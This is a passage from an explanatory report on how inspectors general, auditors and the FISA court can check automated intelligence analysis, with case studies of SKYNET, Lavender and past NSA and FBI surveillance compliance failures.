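Inspectors general are the most independent internal check. They investigate their own agency but also report to Congress, and they can obtain records that an analyst or outside researcher would not see. However, they cannot force an agency to follow their recommendations. The heads of the CIA and the Defense Department can also stop an investigation on certain national security grounds, although they must give Congress their reasons.

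The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA have jointly evaluated how the NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence. Signals intelligence mostly involves finding and selecting communications, so the evaluation is a better model for checking selections than for grading written assessments. An inspector general examining assessments could combine its approach with that of the Defense Department's review of ICD 203, which examined whether evaluation boards were meeting and analysts were receiving training. For AI, the equivalent questions would be whether anyone had tested the automated grader and who could change its criteria.

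Federal inspectors general have less job security than they once appeared to have. In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes found that the removals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued. A president may therefore be able to remove an inspector general unlawfully without having to reinstate them. The offices and their staff continue to work, but a successor has reason to hesitate before investigating something the White House cares about, such as the instructions given to an intelligence model.

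### Which records does a grader need?

An evaluator or inspector who doubts an analyst's judgment can ask the analyst to explain it. When a model made the judgment, the best option is often to run the model again, which requires a record of the original run.

| Record | What it lets a grader find out |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the wording pushed the model towards a conclusion |
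| Search query, ranked results and retrieved documents | Whether the model missed a relevant report |
| Exact model version | Whether other products have the same fault |
| Settings and software tools | Whether the second run is a fair repeat of the first |
| Original outputs and later human edits | Whether the model or a person introduced the mistake |

Suppose an inspector wants to know why an assessment concluded that Country A's batteries were guarding an arms shipment at Port Kessa. With all of these records, the inspector runs the model 20 times, and it reaches the same conclusion in 17 runs, so the published answer was typical of the model. The inspector then adds the imagery report on the decoys, which the original search had missed. The model now reaches that conclusion in only two of 20 runs, which shows that the main fault was in the search. If only three of the first 20 runs had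 supported the published conclusion, the inspector would instead have learned that the agency had relied on an unusual result.

Without the retrieved documents, the inspector could not tell which of these explanations was correct. Searching again months later would not help much, because the document store would have changed. The model may have changed too, so an agency that uses a commercial model needs either its own copy of each version or a contract that guarantees access to old ones.

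Version records also matter for recalls. Suppose an agency discovers in September that a model it has used since May translates the word for "exercise" as "attack". It would have to find every affected product, perhaps hundreds. The recall procedure requires agencies to trace products that relied on a recalled product, but does not mention products that relied on a faulty model. ICD 505's model registry would not identify the affected products, but the agency could find them with a search if each product carried its model version.

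Recalls can also remove evidence that inspectors need. When an agency recalls a report for breaching FISA, recipients must remove it and prevent further use, which presumably covers the copy in a model's records. This protects the people whose communications the agency should not have used, but it means a later inspector could not repeat the model's judgment exactly. The agency could keep the report's identifier, the date and the reason for removal, so that the inspector would know what was missing and which conclusions might have depended on it.

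## How reliable is a machine's judgment about whom to watch?

An inspector who doubts the Port Kessa assessment can at least read its text. When software selects whom to watch, it may leave only a number beside each phone, and one run can produce millions of these numbers. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare the targets are, and better engineering cannot make them less rare.

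### How a score becomes a flag

A classifier scores each phone, person or message based on its *features*, such as the number of cities a phone visits in a month. The agency can flag every case that scores above a threshold, or rank the cases and have analysts work down from the top until they run out of time. In the second approach, the threshold depends on how many analysts the agency has.

The *detection rate* is the share of true targets that the software flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that it flags. An analyst looking at a flag needs a different number, the chance that this particular person is a target, and that also depends on the *base rate*, the share of targets in the whole population:

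share of flags that are right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The share of flags that are correct is the number of targets flagged divided by the total number of people flagged, including innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million phones belong to couriers, and the software detects 90 percent of couriers with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 90 couriers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. The software still classifies about 99 percent of all the phones correctly, and a minister who heard only that figure would expect far more of the flags to be right.

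### The search for couriers in Pakistan

The most detailed public record of such a system is a set of NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in *SKYNET* (2015). The programme, SKYNET, looked for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. This was sensible, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier, partly through calling patterns.

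SKYNET scanned about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. The figure in the slides is a count of phone identifiers, and one person may use several, though accounts of the programme often report it as 55 million people. The software used 80 features of each phone's movements and calls.

The NSA had only seven known courier phones. Analysts trained a model on six of them, checked how it scored the seventh, and repeated this with each phone held out in turn. They also drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. A simple method, which looked for phones close to the couriers' average, had to flag 20 percent of the random phones to catch half the couriers. A *random forest*, which combines the votes of many small decision rules, cut that share to 0.18 percent.

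The analysts then added training data. They searched NSA reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent, while the system still missed half the couriers.

Applied to 55 million phones, a rate of 0.18 percent means about 99,000 innocent phones flagged, and 0.008 percent means about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were to find, so the share of correct flags has to be worked out for several guesses:

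| Courier phones in Pakistan (assumed) | Correct flags at 0.18% | Correct flags at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

With 100 couriers, about one in 89 of the better model's flags would have been correct. That is far better than picking phones at random, which would find a courier once in 550,000 tries, but almost all of the model's flags would still be wrong.

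The two rates are also less certain than they look. A false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent on 100,000 phones is eight phones, so given sampling error alone, the true number of false alarms in Pakistan could be anywhere between roughly 2,000 and 9,000. The detection rate is even less certain, because half of seven is three or four phones, which is compatible with a true rate of 20 percent or 80 percent. It is also unclear whether the seven phones had seven different owners. If one courier used two of them, the model already had data on that courier's habits when it identified the second phone.

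### Is a journalist a courier?

The slides identify the highest-scoring phone that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). It also gives his ID number in the US database of suspected terrorists, so the government had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored him.

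The model measured behavior correctly, since a reporter who covers al-Qaeda does travel and make calls somewhat like a courier. False alarms of this kind fall mostly on journalists, aid workers, drivers and traders, and a test against randomly chosen phones would include hardly any of theirs.

The NSA analysts seem to have taken Zaidan's listing as a sign that the model worked. They drew the same conclusion from the fact that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones. A clearer copy of the results table, published with the slides by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, gives 0.64 as the number expected by chance, so the list was far from random. But being under surveillance does not make someone a courier, and the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides also do not show whether any of the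 21 were among the phones added from the NSA's reports. If they were, the model was partly returning examples that analysts had given it.

### What did the NSA do with the list?

A flag that is right once in 89 times may justify a second look at records the agency already holds, but it could never justify a missile strike. The dispute over SKYNET is therefore mostly about what happened after the scoring, and there is little evidence about that.

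Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, which summarises an investigation by Ars Technica UK, reports that Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group called the NSA's method "bad science". Ball objected that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that the results would be worthless if the model were tested on its own training records. The first objection is hard to answer, but the second does not apply to the seven phones, because the analysts held each one out of the training data. Ball was milder in speaking to SC Magazine, where he called the random forest a good algorithm but said that its training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate.

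The 99,000 false alarms that critics usually cite come from the weaker of the two models. Popular Science also points out that US drone strikes in Pakistan had killed 3,994 people since 2004, so the government cannot have been treating every match as a target. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected the algorithm to have an advisory role, with human analysts making the final decisions, adding, "or at least I would hope so".

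A second set of slides supports that reading. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists three stages, ending with "analytic triage", and The Intercept's *SKYNET* lists the courier model among several items, including simple rules such as low use with incoming calls only. The June 2012 slides describe their results as preliminary. A 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, points the other way: "we kill people based on metadata" (records of who called whom, when and where). Hayden was not talking about SKYNET in particular, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the programme's output. Advisory use is the likelier explanation, but nothing public shows how many of the flagged people the agency went on to watch, or whether a score ever contributed to a strike.

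### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system with much graver consequences. According to their investigation, as summarised in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), software called Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives from photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point the list of potential assassination targets reportedly held as many as 37,000 people.

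The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the people marked were marked by mistake. According to a copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database, some had only a loose connection to militant groups and some had none. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly included.

This 10 percent is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas SKYNET's 0.18 percent is the share of innocent phones that were flagged. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 mistakes would be a false-alarm rate of about 0.17 percent, almost the same as that of SKYNET's first model. Lavender's flags would still be right nine times in ten because militants were much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. The Lavender figures depend on how the army measured errors. The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, which suggests that the army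 did not define "operative" very strictly.

One source said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Longreads (2024) quotes the investigation's claim that officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's choice. Checking a target's sex can catch a woman listed by mistake, but it cannot distinguish a militant from a male civilian. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would have taken about 130 people a month, a large effort in wartime but one an army could manage. An officer quoted by Common Dreams defended the choice: "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target".

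The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account and, in a statement to the Guardian, denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". An explanation from the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, adds that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for targeting them. It says an analyst must make the identification, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

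Some of the conflict is between rules and practice, since an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. But the army also denies that any prediction took place, which is inconsistent with a score from 1 to 100. Fortune, which published Meyer's article, could not verify the sources' accounts, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of seconds-long approvals. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the army's systems. The approval logs would settle much of the dispute. They should show how long each approval took and how many names the officers rejected, and an officer who approved all of a thousand names was not reviewing them.

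### Language models and intercepted conversations

Lavender reportedly sorted people by patterns in data. A later investigation concerns software that processes what they say. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, about 100 billion words by one source's count. Three security sources confirmed that the model existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had deployed it.

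Ordinary chat with no intelligence value was especially useful for training the model because spoken Arabic is scarce online. The finished model would answer questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. Ori Goshen, whose company's staff worked on the project as reservists, saw great value in this but warned that such models sometimes give answers that make no sense. An invented meeting between two men is easier to mistake for evidence than a wrong score, which is at least recognisable as a score.

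Smaller models were already in use. Two sources said these helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers, and a third source described a model that looked for words suggesting "troublemaking". It is hard to define a false alarm for these flags, because a model may identify anger perfectly and most angry people never attack anyone.

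The sources worried less about accuracy than about the number of arrests. One mentioned a division commander who "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". A quota like that sets the threshold for arrest by itself. If 20 people in the area were planning attacks that month, at least 80 of the 100 people arrested would not be planning one, however good the model. The army did not answer specific questions, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

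### Who is flagging people in 2026?

The most recent public examples in the United States come from border and immigration enforcement. *Federal Agents Are Secretly Monitoring Americans' Financial Transactions* (Landymore, 2026) reports that secretive "predictive policing" units of the Border Patrol analyse Americans' financial activity to choose whom to pull over. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has an app that maps "potential deportation targets" in an area. Agents have also photographed protesters and observers with an app that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says can "determine or verify" a person's identity.

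The last two examples come from Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes much of the administration's programme. She writes that DHS avoids stricter rules by not classifying its AI tools as high-risk, on the ground that a person reviews the output. She considers this a fallacy because the output influences the person.

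DHS has a point if its reviewers have independent evidence and the time to use it. A tool that suggests where to look is less dangerous than one that decides. But the aircraft experiments showed that having a reviewer proves very little, and an agency can add one to nearly any system.

Traffic stops should be easier to evaluate than most selections, because the agent soon finds contraband or doesn't. The Border Patrol could publish the share of its financially motivated stops that found what the software predicted, next to the share for ordinary stops. It would have to leave out unrelated offences, since officers who stop enough cars will always find some.

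Published records of government AI are poor. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. Intelligence agencies disclose even less. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the anti-surveillance group Privacy International, finds only that agencies' AI can "likely" identify intelligence targets and that agencies use it almost entirely in secret. No public document since the SKYNET slides seems to give error rates for an American intelligence system that flags people.

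### Why the analytic standards hardly reach a flag

ICD 203 and ICD 206 apply to analytic products, and a score in a database usually isn't one. Nobody disseminates it to policymakers, and it has no endnotes, source summary statement or rival hypothesis. ODNI's evaluators sample finished papers, so they would never see it. Surveillance law covers who may be watched and what agencies may do with the results, but it does not require an analyst to write down why the person might be innocent.

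Assuming there were 100 couriers in Pakistan, a phone flagged by the better SKYNET model had a 1.1 percent chance of being a courier's, which would be "almost no chance" on the ICD 203 scale. The weaker model's 0.05 percent falls below the bottom of the scale. A database entry that reads only "courier" does not show either probability.

The open-source citation standard, ICS 206-01, comes closest to what is needed, because it calls for a tool's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. But precision depends on the population as well as the model, so an agency could honestly report a test result that badly misleads its readers. Suppose an agency tested SKYNET's first model on 1,000 courier phones and 1,000 ordinary ones. It would flag 500 couriers and about two others, for a precision of 99.6 percent. In Pakistan, with 100 couriers among 55 million phones, the same model's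 precision would be 0.05 percent.

A flag could carry a short note instead of just a score. An invented example might read: "About 1 in 90 phones with this score belongs to a courier. The main reasons for the score are that the phone often travels between Peshawar and Lahore and only receives calls. A reporter, driver or trader could show the same pattern. The model was trained on seven confirmed phones." Software could fill in most of this, but the first sentence would be hard because the agency would need to know how many flags turn out to be right.

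Agencies seldom learn how reliable a model is by accident, because people who are wrongly watched don't complain and couriers the model missed don't appear in any file. An agency would have to investigate a random sample of flags thoroughly and record the mistakes. A hundred flags would be enough to distinguish a model that is right half the time from one that is right one time in 90. Misses are much harder to count. If one phone in 550,000 belongs to a courier, a random sample of unflagged phones would need to be enormous to include even one, so the agency would have to rely on couriers it discovered by other means.

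### The case for letting machines select

Agencies have to choose whom to watch, and people choose badly too. If Zaidan was not a member of al-Qaeda, someone had already wrongly labeled him one before SKYNET scored his phone. A human officer's hunch has no measured false-alarm rate. The IDF argues that its tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error by bringing the relevant sources together. This is plausible, but the IDF gives no figures.

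Defenders can also argue that better filtering means less intrusion. One traditional method is to start from a known phone and follow its contacts. If every phone had contact with 100 others, two steps out from seven couriers would bring in about 70,000 phones, most of them linked to a courier only through someone else. SKYNET did not use contact chains, and its better model would have flagged about 4,400 innocent phones, so analysts would have read about fewer people's lives.

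That comparison leaves out the 55 million phones whose records the NSA had to collect and process first. Whether scanning those records counts as a search is a question for the courts, but an agency that has built such a collection can later use it for other purposes. Contact chaining from seven phones does not require a collection that large. The argument is stronger when an agency runs a narrow filter over data that it already holds lawfully and would otherwise have people read.

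A second check can also make weak flags useful. Suppose analysts examine the better model's 4,450 flags, 50 of which are couriers, and their check keeps 90 percent of the couriers and wrongly passes 1 percent of everyone else. This would leave 45 couriers and 44 innocent people, so about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Checking the flags at half an hour each would take about 2,200 hours, little more than a year's work for one person. The weaker model's 99,000 flags would take about 30 people a year to check and would still leave 990 innocent suspects.

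The arithmetic holds only if the second check uses different evidence from the first. An analyst who looked at Zaidan's travel and then at his contacts would have found that he knew several senior members of al-Qaeda, and might well have concluded that he was a courier. Reading his published articles would have been a better test.

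## What did earlier surveillance failures show about checking automated systems?

Far more is public about earlier surveillance failures than about the models agencies use now, because court opinions and inspector general reports describe those failures. In several cases, overseers spent years approving a system that did not work as they believed. Three of the failures involved ordinary software for matching, collecting or searching data, and one involved written applications. None involved machine learning, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

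### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006, the FISC began allowing the NSA to collect American phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, and nearly all of them concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating. As a condition, the NSA could search the records only for numbers that it suspected, based on facts it could state, of a link to terrorism.

That August, the NSA told the court that it kept an "alert list" of 3,980 numbers, which software compared with new phone records every day. It said that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and that every domestic number either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a number that qualified. The NSA gave a similar description in every later report until December 2008.

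In fact, only 1,935 of the list's 17,835 numbers, about 11 percent, had such approval on 15 January, according to a 2 March order (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). The NSA listed any number that interested its counterterrorism analysts and required approval only for further analysis after a match. Some staff apparently believed that the court's rule covered only "archived" records, not those still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would have let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing when to archive a record.

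The government reported the problem to the court on 15 January 2009, after about two years and eight months. An NSA lawyer had drafted the original description and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA later explained that its lawyers and signals intelligence staff had understood the terms differently. It also admitted that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system.

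Some earlier repairs had failed. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising that they were in the restricted data. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst never installed the new version, and two others used 280 unapproved numbers despite the change. In February 2009, during an engineering review, the NSA discovered a second tool that had routinely searched the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

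The Justice Department (2009) admitted that the descriptions were inaccurate but asked the court to leave its order unchanged because repairs were under way. Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval for each intelligence search unless there was an imminent threat to life. He also required a sworn statement that the NSA had tested its technical fixes and shown that they worked.

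The problems continued after this. According to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) case summary for a legal archive, the NSA found in its review that, in breach of the rules, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to see some data. In September 2009, the NSA told the court about further incidents.

### Domestic messages in upstream collection

Under Section 702, the NSA collects some messages from internet companies and others, through *upstream collection*, from the cables that carry internet traffic. On 2 May 2011, the government sent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a letter headed "Clarification". According to the court's later account, the government disclosed in this letter for the first time that upstream software collected entire "transactions", which could include data unrelated to the target.

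A transaction can contain many messages. If a webmail service sent someone a page of 15 emails and one mentioned a target's address, the NSA could collect all 15, including an email between two people in Ohio. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government told the court in June that it collected such domestic messages only incidentally.

To find out how often this happened, reviewers read a sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions that the NSA collected upstream in the first half of 2011. emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013), a blog post that lists the opinion's main figures, gives an estimate of 996 to 4,965 bundles containing wholly domestic messages. About 23,000 other transactions each consisted of a single domestic message. At that rate, the NSA would have collected roughly 48,000 to 56,000 transactions of the two kinds combined each year. These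 made up only about 0.2 percent of upstream collection, so an overseer who looked at a few dozen examples would probably have seen none.

The practice had apparently lasted about three years, since collection under Section 702 began in 2008. Judge John Bates accepted, according to Lawfare, that the NSA could not technically avoid collecting some of these bundles, but he objected to the rules for handling them afterwards. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2011) held on 3 October that these rules violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

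The NSA then agreed to separate the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages and to delete upstream data sooner, and the court approved the new rules that November. In 2017, after finding that analysts were breaking a ban on searching upstream data for Americans, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

### The FBI's improper searches

The FBI receives a small part of the Section 702 collection and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. FBI staff must have specific facts suggesting that a search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI assured the court in its procedures that staff would apply this standard, and for several years Justice Department audits found no significant problem.

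From about 2016, the same auditors found a growing number of improper searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces many of them to staff who misunderstood the standard and to "batch jobs", which ran many searches on a single justification. One set of batch jobs covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. FBI staff also improperly searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 Capitol attack, and members of Congress. Wikipedia's *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022.

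Some staff did not know they were searching intercepted messages. Until 2021, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out. The FBI chose this default so that staff would not miss a threat.

The FISC ruled in 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began requiring a written reason for each search for an American in 2019, but let users pick one from a menu. In 2021, it replaced the menu with a free-text box, required a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs and excluded Section 702 data by default. A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, required prior approval and a Justice Department audit for every search for an American.

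Reported searches fell sharply. The figures up to 2024 come from the inspector general, and the last figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Year to November | Reported FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One investigation into foreign hackers caused most of the increase in 2021, so 2020 is a better baseline. The number still fell by 86 percent from 2020 to 2022, and the new default setting probably caused much of that drop.

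Compliance improved too. Justice Department auditors found that 127 of 9,089 searches in the year after the 2024 law broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. About half of the 127 met the legal standard but failed to meet another requirement, such as prior approval. The inspector general relied on the auditors' judgments and did not check individual searches.

### The filters that nobody counted

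The figure of 9,089 was incomplete. The FBI's main search system had a filter that listed everyone in contact with a surveillance target and let staff pick a person and read their messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so the system did not require a reason or approval and kept no record of each use.

Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024 and promptly told the court. They took months to conclude that using it counted as a search, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. The FBI later turned it back on with the usual prompts and records. The lawyers thought most uses of the filter had probably met the legal standard, since it only narrowed an earlier search, but they could not check because there was no history of its use. It is also unclear how long the filter had been in use.

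Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown, and warns that other tools may have the same fault. Goitein (2026) made a similar point to Congress about the rate of violations. Counting the missing searches could lower the compliance rate. If FBI staff had used the filter to read Americans' messages 5,000 times during the audited year, each time without the required approval, the rate would have been about 64 percent.

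The warning about other tools now looks justified. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that in March 2026 a FISC judge objected to tools the agencies had built to sift raw data, including filters used by the FBI and the NSA. *Senators* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records. The judge still approved another year of collection.

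In April, the Justice Department was appealing the ruling on the tools, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The opinion was still secret on 24 November, when EPIC sued to obtain it, so the public cannot tell whether the agencies knew that their filters had the same fault the FBI had repaired.

### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016, the FBI asked the FISC for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected Russian agent. The court approved this application and three renewals. Although people rather than an automated system chose and wrote up the evidence, the court depended on the FBI's account of it, much as it had depended on the NSA's account of the alert list.

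The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that the four applications contained 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court about Page's past relationship with another US agency, to which he had provided information about his contacts with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was not a source for that agency. The FBI had also left out information that undermined reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, on which the applications partly relied.

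The surveillance lasted almost a year. More than three years passed between the first application and the inspector general's report.

The FBI already had a safeguard, the *Woods procedures*, which require a file containing a supporting document for each fact in an application. The inspector general checked compliance in a sample of 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the files for four of them, and auditors found an average of about 20 apparent errors or unsupported facts per application in the other 25. The final audit, in September 2021, reported missing or incomplete files for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

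These numbers do not mean that the court should have rejected all of those applications. The Justice Department told the court that it had found 209 errors in the sample and considered only four material. But a Woods file shows only whether the facts in an application have support. It cannot reveal facts that the FBI left out, and omissions were among the most serious faults in the Page applications. Endnotes in an intelligence assessment cannot reveal omissions either.

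In August 2020, Attorney General William Barr authorised a new FBI office to audit applications and searches. The office was never fully staffed. During the inspector general's 2025 review, the office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. That year, the FBI moved the office into another division and eliminated its senior leadership post.

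### Would AI make such gaps harder to find?

The public findings on these cases do not cover what AI would have changed. AI would probably make some of the causes worse and others easier to fix.

The overseers relied heavily on the agencies' own descriptions. Even the Justice Department lawyers who audited the FBI's searches had no access to its main search system and could only watch staff use it. A model would be harder to describe accurately than the alert list, whose rule could have been explained in a sentence. SKYNET, for example, combined 80 features of each phone's behaviour. A correct description can also become false if a supplier updates the model or someone lowers the threshold for a flag.

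Testing a system would be more reliable than relying on a description of it. Comparing the alert list with the NSA's list of approved numbers would have exposed 15,900 unapproved numbers in minutes, without any AI. For an AI model, an agency could run a fixed set of test cases before and after every update and give the court the results.

Legal terms also stopped matching what the software did. The NSA's staff disagreed about what counted as "archived" data, upstream software collected "transactions" when the court had expected separate messages, and the FBI did not count its filter as a "query". AI could make this problem much worse. The law defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. If an analyst asked a language model, "Who has been helping this target?", the model might find messages by their meaning and name an American whose name nobody had typed into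 a search box. The agency could claim that it had not searched for that person, although the result would be the same as if it had. Engineers and lawyers would need to settle such cases before anyone used the tool.

The government discovered and reported the first three problems itself, but only an inspector general's inquiry exposed the errors about Page. Automated checks could find violations much sooner, because software can examine every recorded search. The FBI's auditors have built a tool called Query Assistant, which rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk, explains the rating, and compares the search with past violations. Its developers were considering machine learning to help staff write better justifications.

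When the inspector general reported in October 2025, nobody yet knew whether the tool improved compliance. Some FBI witnesses worried that staff would rely too much on its scores and abandon legitimate searches that it rated as risky. Software that checks only what the system records as searches would also have missed every use of the FBI's filter. An AI system that runs its own searches could help by keeping an automatic record, but only if its designers decide to include every step.

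Repairs were also slow. The FBI changed its default setting about five years after auditors noticed the rise in improper searches. An agency can correct a central AI system for all its users at once, which might have prevented the problem with the NSA analyst who never installed the new software. But a later update can undo the correction. To check for this, the agency could test each new version with 200 requests that the system should refuse. If the system refused all 200, its true failure rate on similar requests would probably be below 1.5 percent. That would still allow up to 1,500 failures in 100,000 such requests, so the agency would have to keep checking after launch.

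### Do reported errors show that oversight works?

Intelligence agencies argue that most violations are honest mistakes, and that reporting them shows the system works. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for FBI searches for information about Americans. It says the Justice Department reports every violation to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Congress, and the FBI immediately suspends the access of the staff involved.

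Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. The NSA lawyer who drafted the false description of the alert list had asked colleagues to check it. Most of the FBI's recent violations of the search standard involved typing errors or forgotten search limits. The email about Page was altered deliberately, but that seems to have been an exception. Reporting also led to improvements. A government that wanted to conceal the filter probably would not have told the court about it.

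Stricter checks also have drawbacks. Several officials told the inspector general they feared staff were now avoiding searches that could uncover a threat, partly because of the paperwork. Some staff called the penalties for mistakes "FISA jail". But none of the interviewees who ran searches said they were personally reluctant to do so, and nobody had studied why the number of searches had fallen.

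The second part of the argument is weaker. An honest mistake can still expose someone's private messages, and software can repeat it every day. The compliance rate includes only searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. The government did report the alert list, but only after assuring the court for more than two years that the list followed the rules.

Agencies could estimate how many violations they miss by having two teams review the same searches independently. Suppose one team finds 100 violations, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's violations, so its 80 are probably about 40 percent of all violations, which puts the total at about 200. Together the teams found 140, so both missed about 60. The number missed would be higher if the teams tended to notice the same obvious mistakes.

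The FBI's internal auditors and the Justice Department already review the same searches, but they share findings during their reviews, so this method would not work with their current results. The inspector general called the overlap inefficient and recommended that the FBI's auditors look elsewhere. That is reasonable for most searches, but it would be worth having both teams review a random sample without seeing each other's work. They would also need to watch staff use the software, because if a filter leaves no records, both teams would miss it.

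## What can courts review when software does the analysis?

The FISC either judges the evidence about a particular target or, under Section 702, approves general procedures once a year and leaves the choice of targets to the agencies. It approved both the NSA's alert list and the FBI's searches based on descriptions that turned out to be wrong.

Some surveillance never reaches the court. Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a court order, so a programme like SKYNET, which scanned phones in Pakistan, would probably never have come before a judge.

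### Individual applications

To monitor someone inside the United States, the government generally needs an individual order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target, give sworn facts, and state what the government wants to collect and for how long. It must also explain how the agency will limit its use of information about Americans. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the phone or account to be monitored.

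A model's output would appear in an affidavit as one of the sworn facts. The affidavit might state that "analysis of travel and calls indicates that the target is a courier". A judge could not tell from that sentence whether an analyst had spent a month on the question or a classifier had produced a score. The officer who swears to the facts may not know either, if the model's work was a translation or a summary made several steps earlier in the analysis.

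Outsiders can learn little from these decisions. James Boasberg, a former FISC judge, said that in a routine case he signed off on the request without writing an opinion on probable cause, Law360 reports.

### Yearly procedures under Section 702

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the orders the court issued in March remain valid for up to a year. If Congress does not restore the law, the government will generally need individual orders for targets it now chooses itself. Judges would then see many more claims about particular people, including claims that originated with a model's output.

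Each year, the Attorney General and the DNI certify the categories of intelligence they want to collect. They also submit three sets of procedures, none of which names the people the agencies will watch.

| Procedures | What they govern | Where a model could make a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Which foreigners abroad an agency may select | Estimating where someone is, or whether they are worth watching |
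| Minimisation | What agencies keep, delete, mask and share about Americans | Deciding whether a message is relevant or a name is needed |
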